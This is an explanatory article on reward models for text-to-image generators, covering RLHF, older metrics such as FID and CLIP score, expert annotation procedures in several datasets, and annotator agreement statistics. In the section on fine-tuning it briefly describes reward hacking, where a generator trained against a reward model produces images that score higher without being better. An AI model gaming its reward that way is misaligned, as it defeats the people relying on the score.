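# Reward models trained on expert ratings of generated images: annotation cost, annotator bias and whether the approach scales

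## Image generators, human ratings and reward models

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that produces an image from a written description, called a prompt. An image reward model is a separate network that takes a prompt and an image and predicts, as a numerical score, how highly people would rate the image. Developers train it on people's ratings of earlier generated images, then use its scores in place of new ratings to pick the best of several images or to train a generator to make better ones. The method came from work on language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

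Training with reward models is now an ordinary part of building an image generator. The training of Qwen-Image-2.0, Alibaba's image generator, ends with an RLHF stage, and the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) lists separate reward models for aesthetics, portrait quality and the match between text and image, among others. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies a preference reward and rewards for following the prompt to two strong open generators, FLUX.2 and Ideogram 4. The main argument for an automatic rater is the volume of images. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools, or about 6,600 a second.

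### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most of these generators are diffusion models. To train one, engineers take a real picture and mix in random noise, a little at a time, until only noise remains. The network learns to estimate the added noise from the noisy picture and the step number. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and removes some of the estimated noise at each of a few dozen steps. Different starting noise produces a different picture, so one prompt can yield any number of images.

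Two additions make this practical, as Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Diffusion Models*, explain. An autoencoder (a network that compresses images and restores them) shrinks the picture, typically by a factor of eight in height and in width, and all the noising and denoising happens on the compressed version. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, which go into the denoising network as extra input. At each step the generator then makes two noise estimates, one with the prompt and one without, and combines them:

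$$\tilde{\epsilon} = w \cdot \epsilon_{\text{with prompt}} + (1 - w) \cdot \epsilon_{\text{without prompt}}$$

The number $w$ is the guidance scale. At $w = 1$, the generator uses only the estimate made with the prompt. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, defaults to 7.5, which exaggerates the difference the prompt makes.

This procedure does not measure whether anyone likes the result. The training objective approximates likelihood, which is how probable the network makes the training pictures, given their captions. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) points out that most people who use diffusion models want something else, such as a picture that looks good to a human viewer. A generator can easily do well on the training objective and still produce pictures that people dislike. A training set from the web contains blurry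 snapshots and careless captions, and a generator that fits it perfectly will reproduce those flaws in proportion. The training error is also an average over the whole picture, so a sixth finger or a swapped colour may add very little to it, even when it ruins the picture for a viewer.

Another problem is that the text in the training data differs from the prompts users type, according to *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The study's annotators inspected images that Stable Diffusion had generated from real users' prompts and found body problems, such as missing or duplicated limbs, in about 21% of them, averaged across prompt categories.

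### From ratings to a better generator

RLHF attacks the gap in three steps, and a small invented example is enough to show them. Someone types *a red bicycle leaning against a blue door*, and the generator returns four images:

- **A** shows exactly that scene, in flat grey light.
- **B** has the right colours and a lovely evening glow, but the bicycle stands in the middle of the street.
- **C** has the right scene and colours, but the front wheel melts into the frame.
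- **D** is clean and well drawn, with the colours swapped: a blue bicycle against a red door.

Two annotators, Ines and Tom, rank the four images from best to worst. Ines ranks them A, B, D, C. Tom prefers the evening light and minds the wrong colours more than the broken wheel, so he ranks them B, A, C, D. Each ranking gives six preference pairs. A *preference pair* is two images made from the same prompt, with a label for the one the annotator judged better. Ines's pairs include "A over B", while Tom's include "B over A".

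Engineers train a reward model by adjusting a network until the preferred image in each pair tends to get the higher score. They usually make the Bradley–Terry assumption that the probability of a person preferring one image to another is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores. For example, if a reward model trained on many other prompts gives A a score of 1.2, D 0.7, B 0.3 and C −0.9, the gap of 0.9 between A and B corresponds to a 71% chance that a person would choose A over B.

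During fine-tuning, the generator makes new images for a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the generator's weights to make high-scoring images more likely. Ines and Tom don't rate these images. *Seeing Through Preferences* (2026) sets out the standard objective, which is the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the original generator. The penalty matters because the reward model only estimates human judgment, and enough training against it can produce images that score higher without looking any better (reward hacking).

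Another, cheaper option is to leave the generator unchanged, make many images and keep the one with the highest score. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Pick-a-Pic* with 100 images per prompt, varying the starting noise and adding stock phrases such as "award-winning" to the prompt. People preferred the selected image to the generator's plain output about 71% of the time.

The same four images can illustrate two common measures. The *agreement rate* is the share of pairs on which two annotators choose the same image. Ines and Tom disagree about A against B and about C against D, and agree on the other four pairs, so their agreement rate is 4 out of 6, or 67%. *Preference accuracy* is the share of held-out pairs (pairs kept back from training) on which the reward model gives the higher score to the image that the person chose. Against Ines's labels, the model above is wrong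 only about B and D, so its accuracy is 5 out of 6, or 83%. Against Tom's labels, the same scores give an accuracy of 3 out of 6, or 50%, which is what guessing would give. A preference accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whose labels were used and how often those annotators agree with one another.

### Why older automatic measures fell short

Researchers had automatic scores for generated images well before reward models. The most popular is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, from *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017), a paper on an earlier family of generators. To compute it, one runs a large set of real images and a large set of generated images through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and records its internal features for each image. One then takes the mean $m$ and the covariance $C$ of the features in each set and measures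 how far apart the two sets lie:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert m - m_{\text{real}} \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(C + C_{\text{real}} - 2\,(C\,C_{\text{real}})^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID is better. FID doesn't use the prompt, and it scores a whole set of images, so it cannot rank image A above image C.

The CLIP score rates a single image against its prompt. CLIP is a network that converts images and texts into vectors, trained so that the vectors for an image and its caption point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and the prompt's. *CLIPScore* (2021), which proposed the score as a way to judge captions, sets negative values to zero and multiplies the rest by 2.5 for readability.

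Xu and colleagues compared both measures with human judgment on six generators. For each of 100 real users' prompts they took the best of ten images from each generator, ranked the six winners, and counted how often each generator beat the others. The generators came out in this order:

| Generator | Rank by people | Rank by CLIP score | Rank by FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openjourney | 1 | 2 | 5 |
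| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| DALL-E 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Versatile Diffusion | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| CogView 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Rank correlation is 1 when two orders match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. In this comparison, the correlation was 0.60 for the CLIP score, 0.09 for FID and 1.00 for the paper's own reward model, ImageReward.

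These numbers are weak evidence. With six items, a correlation of 0.60 or more occurs by chance about one time in eight. The human ranking in the table came from the same researchers who built the winning reward model. It also used prompts from real users, while the FID values were based on captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. This difference in prompts could explain part of the mismatch, since ImageReward's own correlation dropped to 0.77 when it scored images made from the MS-COCO captions.

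Kirstain and colleagues had people rank images made from MS-COCO captions by nine generators (three models, each at three guidance scales). The correlation between these rankings and FID was −0.900, whereas a measure unrelated to human preference should give a correlation near zero. They suspect the guidance scale explains the negative correlation. Strong guidance produces vivid images, which people tend to like but which look less like amateur photographs, and FID penalizes every departure from the reference photographs.

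The evidence on realism comes from a much larger experiment. For *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023), over 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 responses on images from 41 generators, and the measure of realism was how often they failed to tell generated images from real ones. Diffusion models fooled them most, yet had worse FID than their realism deserved. Some of the trouble lies in the choice of real images. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, kept one generator fixed and raised the number of denoising steps from 15 to 50, which generally improves the images. Measured against two collections of faces, FID improved along with them. Measured against three broad collections, MS-COCO among them, it got worse. (Lee and Pak used ImageReward as their measure of image quality, so in this study one automatic score is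 testifying against another.)

The CLIP score has a different weakness. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) reports that CLIP's text encoder often treats a sentence as a bag of words, so that "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" come out nearly the same. Image D, with its blue bicycle and red door, contains everything the prompt mentions and could score as well as image A. Each item in Winoground, a benchmark of such cases, has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. People match all of them correctly on 85.5% of items, compared with 16.7% for random guessing and 7.8% for the CLIP score.

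The CLIP score is also not much use for detecting damage to an image. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), a study of how generators depict different cultures, found that as a model edited an image repeatedly, people's quality scores fell by 44% on average while the CLIP score rose slightly.

Training on human ratings did not fix these problems on Winoground. Lin and colleagues also tested three reward models built by fine-tuning CLIP or its relative BLIP on human ratings, and all three scored below chance. ImageReward got 12.8% of the items right, PickScore (the reward model from *Pick-a-Pic*) 6.8% and HPSv2 4.0%. Ratings can teach a network what people like, but whether it can also tell who is doing what to whom depends on the pretrained network it is built on, called the backbone.

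### Who counts as an expert

Papers on reward models use the word "expert" for very different people. In ImageReward, it means paid workers from a professional annotation company. They qualified by studying a rulebook and passing a test of agreement with the researchers, rather than through a career in art. Of these workers, 95.8% had at least a college-level education.

In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) gave professional artists a limited role. Twenty artists labelled 600 pairs of images for a test of candidate annotators. To pass, a candidate had to make the approved choice on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from the set. The annotators who passed did most of the rating.

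In *Aligning Synthetic Medical Images with Clinical Knowledge using Human Feedback*, Sun, Butte and colleagues (2023) had a pathologist inspect synthetic images of bone marrow cells and flag those that were biologically implausible. A band neutrophil, for instance, is a white blood cell with a horseshoe-shaped nucleus, so an image that shows it with a differently shaped nucleus is wrong, however attractive it looks. Even a careful layperson cannot make that judgment. General-purpose scores are no substitute either, since some of the implausible cells scored high for fidelity.

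At the other end are ordinary users. Kirstain and colleagues built a web app in which people typed their own prompts, saw two images and chose their favourite or declared a tie. Unlike hired annotators, these users know what they wanted when they wrote the prompt. Other people were fairly poor at guessing their choices. "Expert human annotators" scored 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for random guessing (above half because ties earned partial credit) and 70.5% for PickScore. Kirstain and colleagues cite this as a reason to prefer real users to expert annotators as the source of labels. But according to a footnote, the experts were the researchers' friends and colleagues, so the result is only weak evidence about trained workers and even weaker evidence about artists, and it can't be applied to pathologists.

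All of these raters work more slowly than a generator produces images. Sun and colleagues could produce as many synthetic cells as they liked, but the pathologist's time limited their dataset. Xu and colleagues needed two months of annotation to cover 8,878 prompts. The cost of ratings therefore matters, as does how much each additional batch improves a reward model.

The biases in the ratings matter just as much. In the ImageReward rulebook for annotators, fidelity and harmlessness outweigh a match with the prompt for most tasks. An annotator who follows it will tend to rank image D, with its swapped colours, above image C, with its melted wheel, as Ines did and Tom did not. A reward model trained on that annotator's labels will pass the same priority on to every generator tuned with it.

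In *HPSv3*, Ma and colleagues argue that earlier datasets are inadequate for judging newer generators because they consist mostly of images from older diffusion models. If ratings become outdated in this way, expert annotation would be a recurring expense with each new generation of models, which would make the method harder to scale.

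## How expert ratings of generated images are collected

Several people shape a label such as "A over B" before it reaches a reward model. Researchers choose the prompts and write the rules, someone sets the hiring test, an annotator makes the choice, and often an inspector checks it. Xu and colleagues published the full manual for ImageReward, so readers can follow their procedure from start to finish. Two later reward models, HPSv3 and Z-Reward, differ from ImageReward in who sets the standard and what a rating contains.

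### Choosing 10,000 prompts

The prompts came from DiffusionDB, a public collection of what people typed into Stable Diffusion and what they got back. Xu and colleagues put its size at 1.8 million prompts and 14 million images. Nobody could rate all of that, and a random sample would repeat popular subjects in nearly the same words. The researchers therefore used a graph to pick a varied subset:

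1. A language model, Sentence-BERT, converts each prompt into a vector, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
2. The program links each prompt to its 150 nearest neighbours.
3. It gives each prompt a score based on how many of those neighbours it has not yet selected, and selects a high-scoring prompt.
4. It recalculates the scores and repeats until it has enough prompts.

A prompt in a crowded region scores high at first, but its score falls as the program selects its neighbours, so later picks tend to come from other regions. The computation grows with the square of the number of prompts, so the researchers split the collection into 100 groups of about 20,000 and selected 100 prompts from each. Two groups could still contribute nearly the same prompt, because the selection ran separately in each. The selected prompts were varied but far from evenly spread across subjects.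 Annotators later filed 3,360 of the 8,878 valid prompts under "People" and 2,407 under "Arts".

For each of 10,000 prompts, the researchers took four to nine existing images from DiffusionDB. A set of $k$ images contains $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, so four images give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The prompts had 177,304 possible pairs in total.

### From a prompt to a ranking

ImageReward's "experts" are contract workers who passed a screening test. Xu and colleagues compared each applicant's answers with the researchers' answers and with the majority choice among annotators, then rejected those with low agreement. This favors conformity as well as care, so someone with training but unusual judgment could fail.

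An annotator began with the prompt alone, assigning it to one of 12 categories and ticking a box if the user's intention was unclear. Other boxes covered sexual or violent content, defamation and personal information. Many prompts named Western artists and styles, so the prompts came with a machine translation into Chinese, and annotators could look up unfamiliar terms with an image search. They could also skip a limited number of tasks, such as those that needed knowledge they lacked.

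Next they scored each image on three seven-point scales:

- **Overall rating.** A 1 means that the image is useless or could do real damage. A 7 means that the annotator cannot think of a way to improve it.
- **Alignment**, or how well the image matches the prompt. A 7 requires every object in the prompt, with the right properties.
- **Fidelity**, or whether things have the shape they should have. Spider-Man has two legs and a unicorn has one horn. A 1 is for an obvious error that spoils the picture, and a 4 is for an obvious but harmless one, such as tyres that have come apart from the body of a car.

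Annotators used seven checkboxes to record specific problems. They ticked one, "repeated generation", for about 3% of images. It applies when the generator draws something twice, such as a horse whose hindquarters continue into a second body. The other six covered faulty bodies, blur, psychological discomfort, sexual content, violence and defamation of a group.

After scoring the images, the annotator ranked them by dragging them into five slots from best to worst. Each slot could hold at most two images, which counted as tied. Nine images therefore produced at least four ties, so at most 32 of the 36 pairs have a winner. The software blocked any ranking that contradicted the annotator's earlier scores, unless the annotator went back and changed them. This keeps the record consistent, but it means that the ranking is not an independent check on the scores.

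Quality inspectors checked every annotation and passed invalid ones to a different annotator. Otherwise, only one person rated each prompt, which Xu and colleagues list as a limitation of their data. Inspectors would find it much harder to detect an annotator's unusual taste than a broken rule.

The valid prompts yielded 136,892 pairs, or 15.4 per prompt, compared with 17.7 before annotation. Ties probably account for most of the difference.

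### How a rule decides a label

Fidelity, harmlessness and a match with the prompt often favour different images. The ImageReward manual usually puts the match last, but it has three more specific rules:

- A clearly better match wins anyway if the image falls only slightly short on fidelity and harmlessness, and the fault does not lie in a sensitive area such as a person's body.
- If two images match the prompt equally well but are harmful in different ways, the one more likely to harm the user ranks lower. If that is unclear, they tie.
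- Repeated generation counts as a milder fault than other errors of fidelity. Between images that match the prompt about equally well, the more realistic one still ranks at least a notch higher.

Suppose the prompt is *a violinist in a yellow coat playing on a rooftop*, and an annotator has three images to rank:

- **E** shows the scene as described, but the violinist's left hand has six fingers.
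- **F** is free of errors in the drawing, but the coat is green.
- **G** shows the scene as described, with a chimney that hovers slightly above the roof.

F beats E because fidelity matters more than matching the prompt, and E's faulty hand rules out the exception. The exception does apply to G, which beats F because its hovering chimney is a slight fault and doesn't affect anyone's body. G also beats E, since both match the prompt and G has the milder error. The ranking is therefore G, F, E. An annotator who put the prompt first would rank F last, which would reverse the label on the pair E and F.

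The reward model receives the label "F over E" without the rule that produced it. Some users would disagree with that label. An illustrator who needs a yellow coat, for example, might well choose E and repaint the hand.

Similarly, the guidelines for HPSv2's data in *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) rank an attractive and faithful image above a distorted or blurry one, even if the distorted one fits the prompt better. Fit to the prompt determines the ranking mainly when the images are about equally appealing. In one example, for the prompt *a cat with two horns on its head*, a well-drawn cat with elf ears instead of horns ranks above a blurry cat with structural faults.

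In the same paper, a table comparing datasets lists the raters as "Expert", but the text describes them as "average annotators rather than experts", with no special training in art appreciation. Seven checkers supervised the 50 contract labellers. Applicants ranked 300 groups of images, and the checkers compared each applicant's top choices with their own. There was no fixed pass mark, so an applicant who often disagreed with the checkers could still be hired by explaining the choices well. In the end, 61% of applicants were hired. This test was less strict than ImageReward's, and it probably led to more varied tastes in the data.

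### HPSv3: artists set the test and other people vote

For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues used professional artists only to set the entrance exam for annotators, which had a pass mark of 16 out of 20. The artists did not label the main dataset, HPDv3.

This exam is good at keeping out people who click at random, since a guesser would pass about 0.6% of the time. It is less good at separating strong candidates from middling ones. Someone who shares the artists' judgment on 80% of all such pairs would pass about 63% of the time, and someone who shares it on 70% would still pass about 24% of the time. (These figures assume that the 20 answers are independent.)

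The people who passed the exam included students, freelancers, teachers, engineers and some artists. Almost nine in ten were between 18 and 40. Ma and colleagues call them "specialist annotators" and "experts", but passing the exam was their only shared qualification.

Ma and colleagues gave annotators a much simpler task than ImageReward did. An annotator saw a prompt and two images and picked one. Instead of a manual with rules for each conflict, annotators got a short paragraph of instructions, which told them to consider detail, artistry, aesthetics and other dimensions together, not to judge by the match with the prompt alone, and to ignore differences in image size. Ma and colleagues set no fixed standard for a correct answer because they considered preference subjective.

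Ma and colleagues had 9 to 19 people vote on each pair of images. In one of their examples, eight of nine voters chose the same image, and voting times ranged from 1.3 to 22.8 seconds. In 1.3 seconds there is hardly enough time to read a long prompt, but one hasty vote has little effect among nine. In ImageReward, one person ranked all the images for a prompt, so there would have been no other votes to offset a hasty choice. Ma and colleagues then trained only on pairs where the voters agreed strongly.

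Some of the labels in HPDv3 came from users of Midjourney, a commercial image generator, rather than from the artists or the voters. The dataset includes 331,955 Midjourney images collected from the chat platform Discord. Users there get four images for each prompt and pick one, and Ma and colleagues used those picks as labels. HPDv3 therefore mixes the votes of screened annotators with the choices of unscreened users who wrote the prompts themselves.

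### Z-Reward: scores tied to example images

*Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026), from the team behind Alibaba's Z-Image generator, has annotators score images on four dimensions: text-image alignment, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility. Each dimension has five levels, described by the errors an image at that level contains. For instance, an image with one or two subtle defects gets a 4, while one with a more noticeable error in the main subject gets a 3.

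Words like "subtle" mean different things to different people, so the manual also has 15 to 20 example images for every level of every dimension, at least 300 in all. To score a new image, an annotator looks for the examples it most resembles. The team keeps adding borderline cases and replacing weak examples with more typical ones.

Annotators score images in two passes. They first score each image according to the manual, then compare images from the same prompt that received the same score. If two images both have a 4 for aesthetics but the annotator can tell them apart side by side, the annotator moves one of them by half a point. The final scale therefore runs from 1 to 5 in half-points. A quality-control annotator reviews the result. The team admits data to the training set only from annotators whose audited accuracy exceeds a threshold.

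Jin and colleagues also drop the highest and lowest scores for an image, but only in the held-out test set, where several people score each one. Images in the training set usually get a single score. If five people give a test image 2, 4, 4, 4.5 and 5, the plain average is 3.9, and the average without the extremes is 4.2. This protects the test against a careless rater, but it also discards the score of a careful rater who noticed something the other four missed.

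Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators and the reward model work from different information. At 1,024 tokens (the units of a model's input) per image, the examples alone would take up about 307,000 tokens, which the team considers too long to include with every image. The model also receives one image at a time, whereas annotators made the half-point adjustments by comparing several. It therefore has to learn to predict a difference between 4 and 4.5 that annotators saw only by comparing images.

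### What each format records

These procedures use different formats, and yes/no checklists and marks on the image itself are also common. The violinist images show what each format captures.

| Format | What the annotator might record | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | F is better than E | The size of the gap, the reason, and whether either image is any good |
| Full ranking | G, then F, then E | The same, though the order covers more images |
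| Numeric score | E gets 3, F gets 5 | The reason, unless each quality has its own scale |
| Checklist | E has obvious errors in the hands, F does not | Anything that is not on the list |
| Marks | E: a click on the hand. F: clicks on the coat and on the word "yellow" | How much each flaw matters |

Annotators who compare images in pairs don't need to share a rating scale. A harsh annotator and a generous one can prefer the same image even if they would never agree on its score. But a reluctant choice between two nearly equal images produces the same label as a confident choice, and only repeated votes on the same pair can distinguish the two.

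Ranking several images yields many pairs for little extra work. Wu and colleagues obtained 645,090 pairs from 107,515 rankings of four images, each made by one person. But pairs from the same ranking are not independent evidence. If an annotator overlooks a faulty hand and ranks the worst of nine images first, eight pairs are labelled incorrectly.

Numeric scores can place images from different prompts on one scale, and they show how far apart two images are. Jin and colleagues chose them partly for this reason. A preference label such as "F over E" records only which image is better, so training on it under the Bradley–Terry model rewards the network for widening the gap between the two images' scores without limit. Numeric scores of 5 and 3 instead set a target gap of 2.

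The weakness of numerical ratings is that every rater has to use the numbers in the same way. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) points out that many studies label only the ends of the scale, such as 1 for "worst" and 5 for "best", and leave each rater to decide what a 3 means. ImageReward's manual describes the middle of its fidelity scale but not the middle of its other two scales. Z-Reward's example images address the problem much more thoroughly.

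### VisionReward's checklist

With a checklist, annotators answer small questions about each image, and a formula weights their answers. *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 48,000 images, drawn equally from ImageReward's dataset, Pick-a-Pic and HPSv2's dataset. (Jiazheng Xu led both ImageReward and VisionReward.) The "experts" were again contract workers, trained and selected by the researchers and an annotation company. Their manual gave more than ten examples for each judgment.

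For each aspect of an image, the annotators chose from a graded list. For hands, the options are "perfect", "mostly correct", "minor errors", "obvious errors" and "serious errors", with a separate option for images without hands. The researchers then converted each choice into several yes-or-no answers. For example, "minor errors" became a no to "Are the human hands perfect?" and a yes to "Do the human hands avoid serious errors?"

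Annotators made only 17 choices per image, which were then converted into answers to about 60 questions. The dataset's 3 million answers therefore come from roughly 800,000 separate human judgments.

A vision-language model learns to answer the questions for new images, and the reward is a weighted count of its yes answers:

$$R = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad x_i = 1 \text{ if the answer to question } i \text{ is yes, otherwise } 0$$

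The researchers found the weights $w_i$ by fitting a logistic regression to 44,000 existing preference pairs. The regression chooses the weights that best predict the preferred image from the difference in answers. An advantage is that anyone can read the weights to see what the reward model favours.

Twenty-seven of the 60 questions listed with the results have a weight of zero in the final score, including whether the colours are beautiful and whether the image details are realistic. Many questions overlap, so one can make another redundant, and the fitting procedure sets any negative weight to zero. Much of the annotators' work therefore doesn't affect the score, although it can still help diagnose a generator's faults.

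The question of whether the image shows what the prompt describes has by far the largest weight, 2.354, followed by "Is the image not empty?" at 0.583. Yet the annotators answered every question except the one about the prompt. For images, Xu and colleagues used VQAScore for that question, an automatic measure that Lin and colleagues proposed.

These weights would probably reverse the label on the violinist. Image E loses three yes answers for the six-fingered hand (hands perfect, body completely correct, no obvious body errors), with a combined weight of 0.209. Image F loses some or all of 2.354 for the green coat. E would therefore win unless the wrong colour barely lowered F's VQAScore. The reversal is surprising, since the 44,000 pairs came from ImageReward and HPSv2, where the manuals favour fidelity.

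This may be partly because the network is bad at judging hands. Its answers matched the annotators' 38% of the time on "Do the human hands avoid obvious errors?" and 26% of the time on whether hands are "essentially correct". These are yes/no questions, so the opposite answers would have been more accurate. A regression cannot put much weight on such answers, however much people care about hands, so the reward can miss a quality that the checklist correctly asks annotators to judge.

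### Marking the faulty region and the missing word

None of the formats described so far records where in the image a fault lies. *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) describes RichHF-18K, a dataset for which annotators marked the location of faults. The 27 annotators were not selected for artistic or specialist expertise. They trained on written guidelines, with 4 to 10 examples for each definition, and went through calibration before starting. They annotated about 18,000 images from Pick-a-Pic, most of them photorealistic.

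An annotator first clicks on anything distorted or implausible, and on any region that contradicts the prompt. Each click covers a disk with a radius of one-twentieth of the image's height. Liang and colleagues preferred clicks to drawn boxes because clicks are much faster and can cover irregular shapes. The annotator then clicks on the words in the prompt that the image does not match. The annotator gives scores from 1 to 5 for plausibility, alignment, aesthetics and overall quality last, so the scores are based on faults already located.

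Three people annotate each image. Liang and colleagues average their scores and take a majority vote on each word of the prompt. They draw each click as a disk and average the three people's disks into a heatmap, so if two of the three click on the violinist's hand, that spot has a value of two-thirds. A network trained on these heatmaps can predict where a new image is faulty, and a generator can then repaint only that part. This would not be possible with labels that only record which of two images is better.

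Raters may also find it easier to agree on where a fault is than on a score. *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) compared the two formats on 30 prompts that tend to produce visible faults. It reports "substantial disagreement" when raters scored the whole image, and an agreement of 0.82 when they brushed over the faulty area (1 is perfect, 0 is chance). The estimate is rough because there were so few prompts, and its confidence interval runs from 0.56 to 0.89.

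When marking faults, annotators clicked on faces and hands more than necessary, perhaps because people naturally look there first. Liang and colleagues noticed this and gave them frequent feedback to make them less fussy. One person's click is also enough to leave a trace on the averaged map. *ImageDoctor* (2025), a later paper on a model for locating faults, reports that only 69 of the 955 test images have an empty distortion map.

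In RichHF-18K, a word the annotator doesn't click counts as correct, whether the annotator checked it or overlooked it. *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (2024) describes a stricter version, in which raters mark every word as "aligned", "unsure" or "not aligned". That removes the ambiguity, but a 20-word prompt then takes 20 decisions. Some faults also have no location in the image. If the violinist is missing from the rooftop, the annotator can only click on the word "violinist".

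## How often annotators disagree and what that does to accuracy

Most training labels in ImageReward, HPSv2 and Z-Reward each come from one annotator, so it matters how often a second person would have chosen differently. Xu and colleagues measured this for ImageReward on 778 pairs of images from 40 extra prompts. Two annotators (contract workers who had passed the screening test) chose the same image in 65.3% of the pairs, as did a researcher and an annotator. Two researchers agreed on 71.2%. Two people choosing at random would agree on half the pairs on average, so the annotators' agreement was closer to chance than to full agreement.

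The researchers wrote the annotation manual, which may explain why they agreed with one another more often than the annotators did. But the margins on these figures are wide (±5.6 points for annotators and ±11.1 for researchers), so the difference could also be due to chance.

The same test compared people with an "annotator ensemble", meaning the image that most annotators preferred. According to the published table, one annotator matched the ensemble on only 53.9% of pairs, less often than one annotator matched another. The opposite would be expected. If seven people in ten prefer image A, a randomly chosen person sides with the majority 70% of the time, but two randomly chosen people agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The ensemble figures therefore probably contain an error or reflect an unexplained treatment of ties. They are best not relied on, although Wu and colleagues list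 the same 53.9% as a human benchmark in their paper on HPSv2.

### Correcting for chance

An agreement rate can look high even when the annotators pay no attention. Suppose two people check images for faulty hands, and each flags 10% of them at random. They would agree on about 82% of the images, the 81% that both pass plus the 1% that both flag.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this when there are two annotators:

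$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the agreement rate and $P_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance rate, so the two inattentive checkers have a kappa of 0.

For a less extreme case, suppose Ines and Tom each pass or fail 100 images. Ines passes 80 and Tom passes 70. They both pass 62 and both fail 12, so they agree on 74%. If their decisions were unrelated, both would pass 56% of the images (0.8 × 0.7) and both would fail 6% (0.2 × 0.3), so they would agree on 62% by chance. Kappa is then (0.74 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or 0.32.

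Fleiss' kappa uses the same formula for any number of annotators. $P_o$ is the share of annotator pairs that agree on an image, averaged over all images. $P_e$ is the sum of the squared shares of each answer, after pooling all annotators' answers. Passes make up 75% of Ines and Tom's pooled answers, so chance agreement is 62.5% and Fleiss' kappa is 0.31.

For preference pairs shown in random order, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one. If every pair in ImageReward's test had a winner, the annotators' 65.3% agreement rate corresponds to a kappa of 0.31.

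Correcting for chance agreement can reverse a comparison between datasets. *ServImage* (Ji, Yang et al., 2026) collected 1,070 paid design jobs from two Chinese crowdsourcing platforms and had 16 image generators attempt them. Trained annotators then decided whether each image would be accepted and paid for under the original contract. Two annotators agreed on 67.92% of 2,000 randomly sampled images, slightly more than ImageReward's annotators did. But the acceptance rates of the 16 generators average only about 31%, and two people who accept 31% of images at random would agree about 58% of the time. Kappa is therefore roughly 0.24, below ImageReward's 0.31.

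Fleiss' kappa treats a 3 against a 4 on a rating scale as just as much of a disagreement as a 1 against a 4, so scales with many levels tend to get low scores. *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), a paper on reward models for generated video, cites a kappa below 0.1 from one trial of a multi-level scale and contrasts it with agreement of about 89% on VisionReward's yes/no checklist. But the 89% is not corrected for chance, and hardly any image can fail a question such as "Is the image not empty?", so some of that agreement probably comes from chance.

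### Why the published figures differ

Li, Han and colleagues (2026) report the highest recent rate of agreement between annotators, 83.8%, in *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*. They trained a generator on pictures of coloured shapes, then asked people to compare its images with the original generator's on 160 everyday prompts.

| Study | What people judged | Agreement | Kappa |
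|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Two Stable Diffusion images | 65.3% | about 0.31 |
| Wu and colleagues | Two images, from nine generators and a photo collection | 78.1% | about 0.56 |
| Lian and colleagues | One video, pass or fail | 77.3% | 0.49 |
| Lian and colleagues | Two videos | 54.7% | 0.35 |
| Ji and colleagues | One image, pay or reject | 67.9% | about 0.24 |
| Li and colleagues | Images from a generator before and after training | 83.8% | – |

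(The kappas marked "about" are estimates from the published rates.)

The agreement rates in the table depend heavily on which images the annotators compared, so they shouldn't be read as a ranking of annotators. Ten people ranked every set of images in the HPSv2 test data, and Wu and colleagues break down their agreement by pair of generators. It was 93.1% for Stable Diffusion 2.0 against GLIDE, a much weaker generator, and 61.6% for FuseDream against VQGAN+CLIP, two older systems of similar quality. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 against Stable Diffusion 2.0 it was 65.2%, almost exactly the rate among ImageReward's annotators, who also compared Stable Diffusion images with one another. The 13-point gap between the two datasets may therefore have little to do with the annotators.

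The same applies to the 83.8% figure. People preferred the trained generator 71.6% of the time in that comparison. Two people who chose it at that rate without looking at the images would agree on 59% of the pairs by chance.

The number of possible answers also affects agreement. Five annotators took part in both of SoliReward's tests. The agreement rates and kappas imply that chance agreement was about 55% for the pass/fail task and 30% for the comparison. With three possible answers, chance agreement cannot fall below 33%, so the comparison presumably offered at least four, such as "both good" and "both bad". The 23-point gap in raw agreement therefore overstates the advantage of pass/fail judgments, though their kappa is still higher.

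Ma and colleagues also report a measure they call convergence, which averages 59.9% for HPDv2, the dataset behind HPSv2, and 76.5% for their own HPDv3. They conclude that HPDv3 is the better-built dataset. The paper gives no formula for convergence, but it can't be the ordinary agreement rate between two annotators, because Wu and colleagues put that at 78.1% for HPDv2's test data. Even simple measures of agreement can give different values for the same votes. If eight of nine people choose one image, 89% of them support it, but only 28 of the 36 possible pairs of voters (78%) agree.

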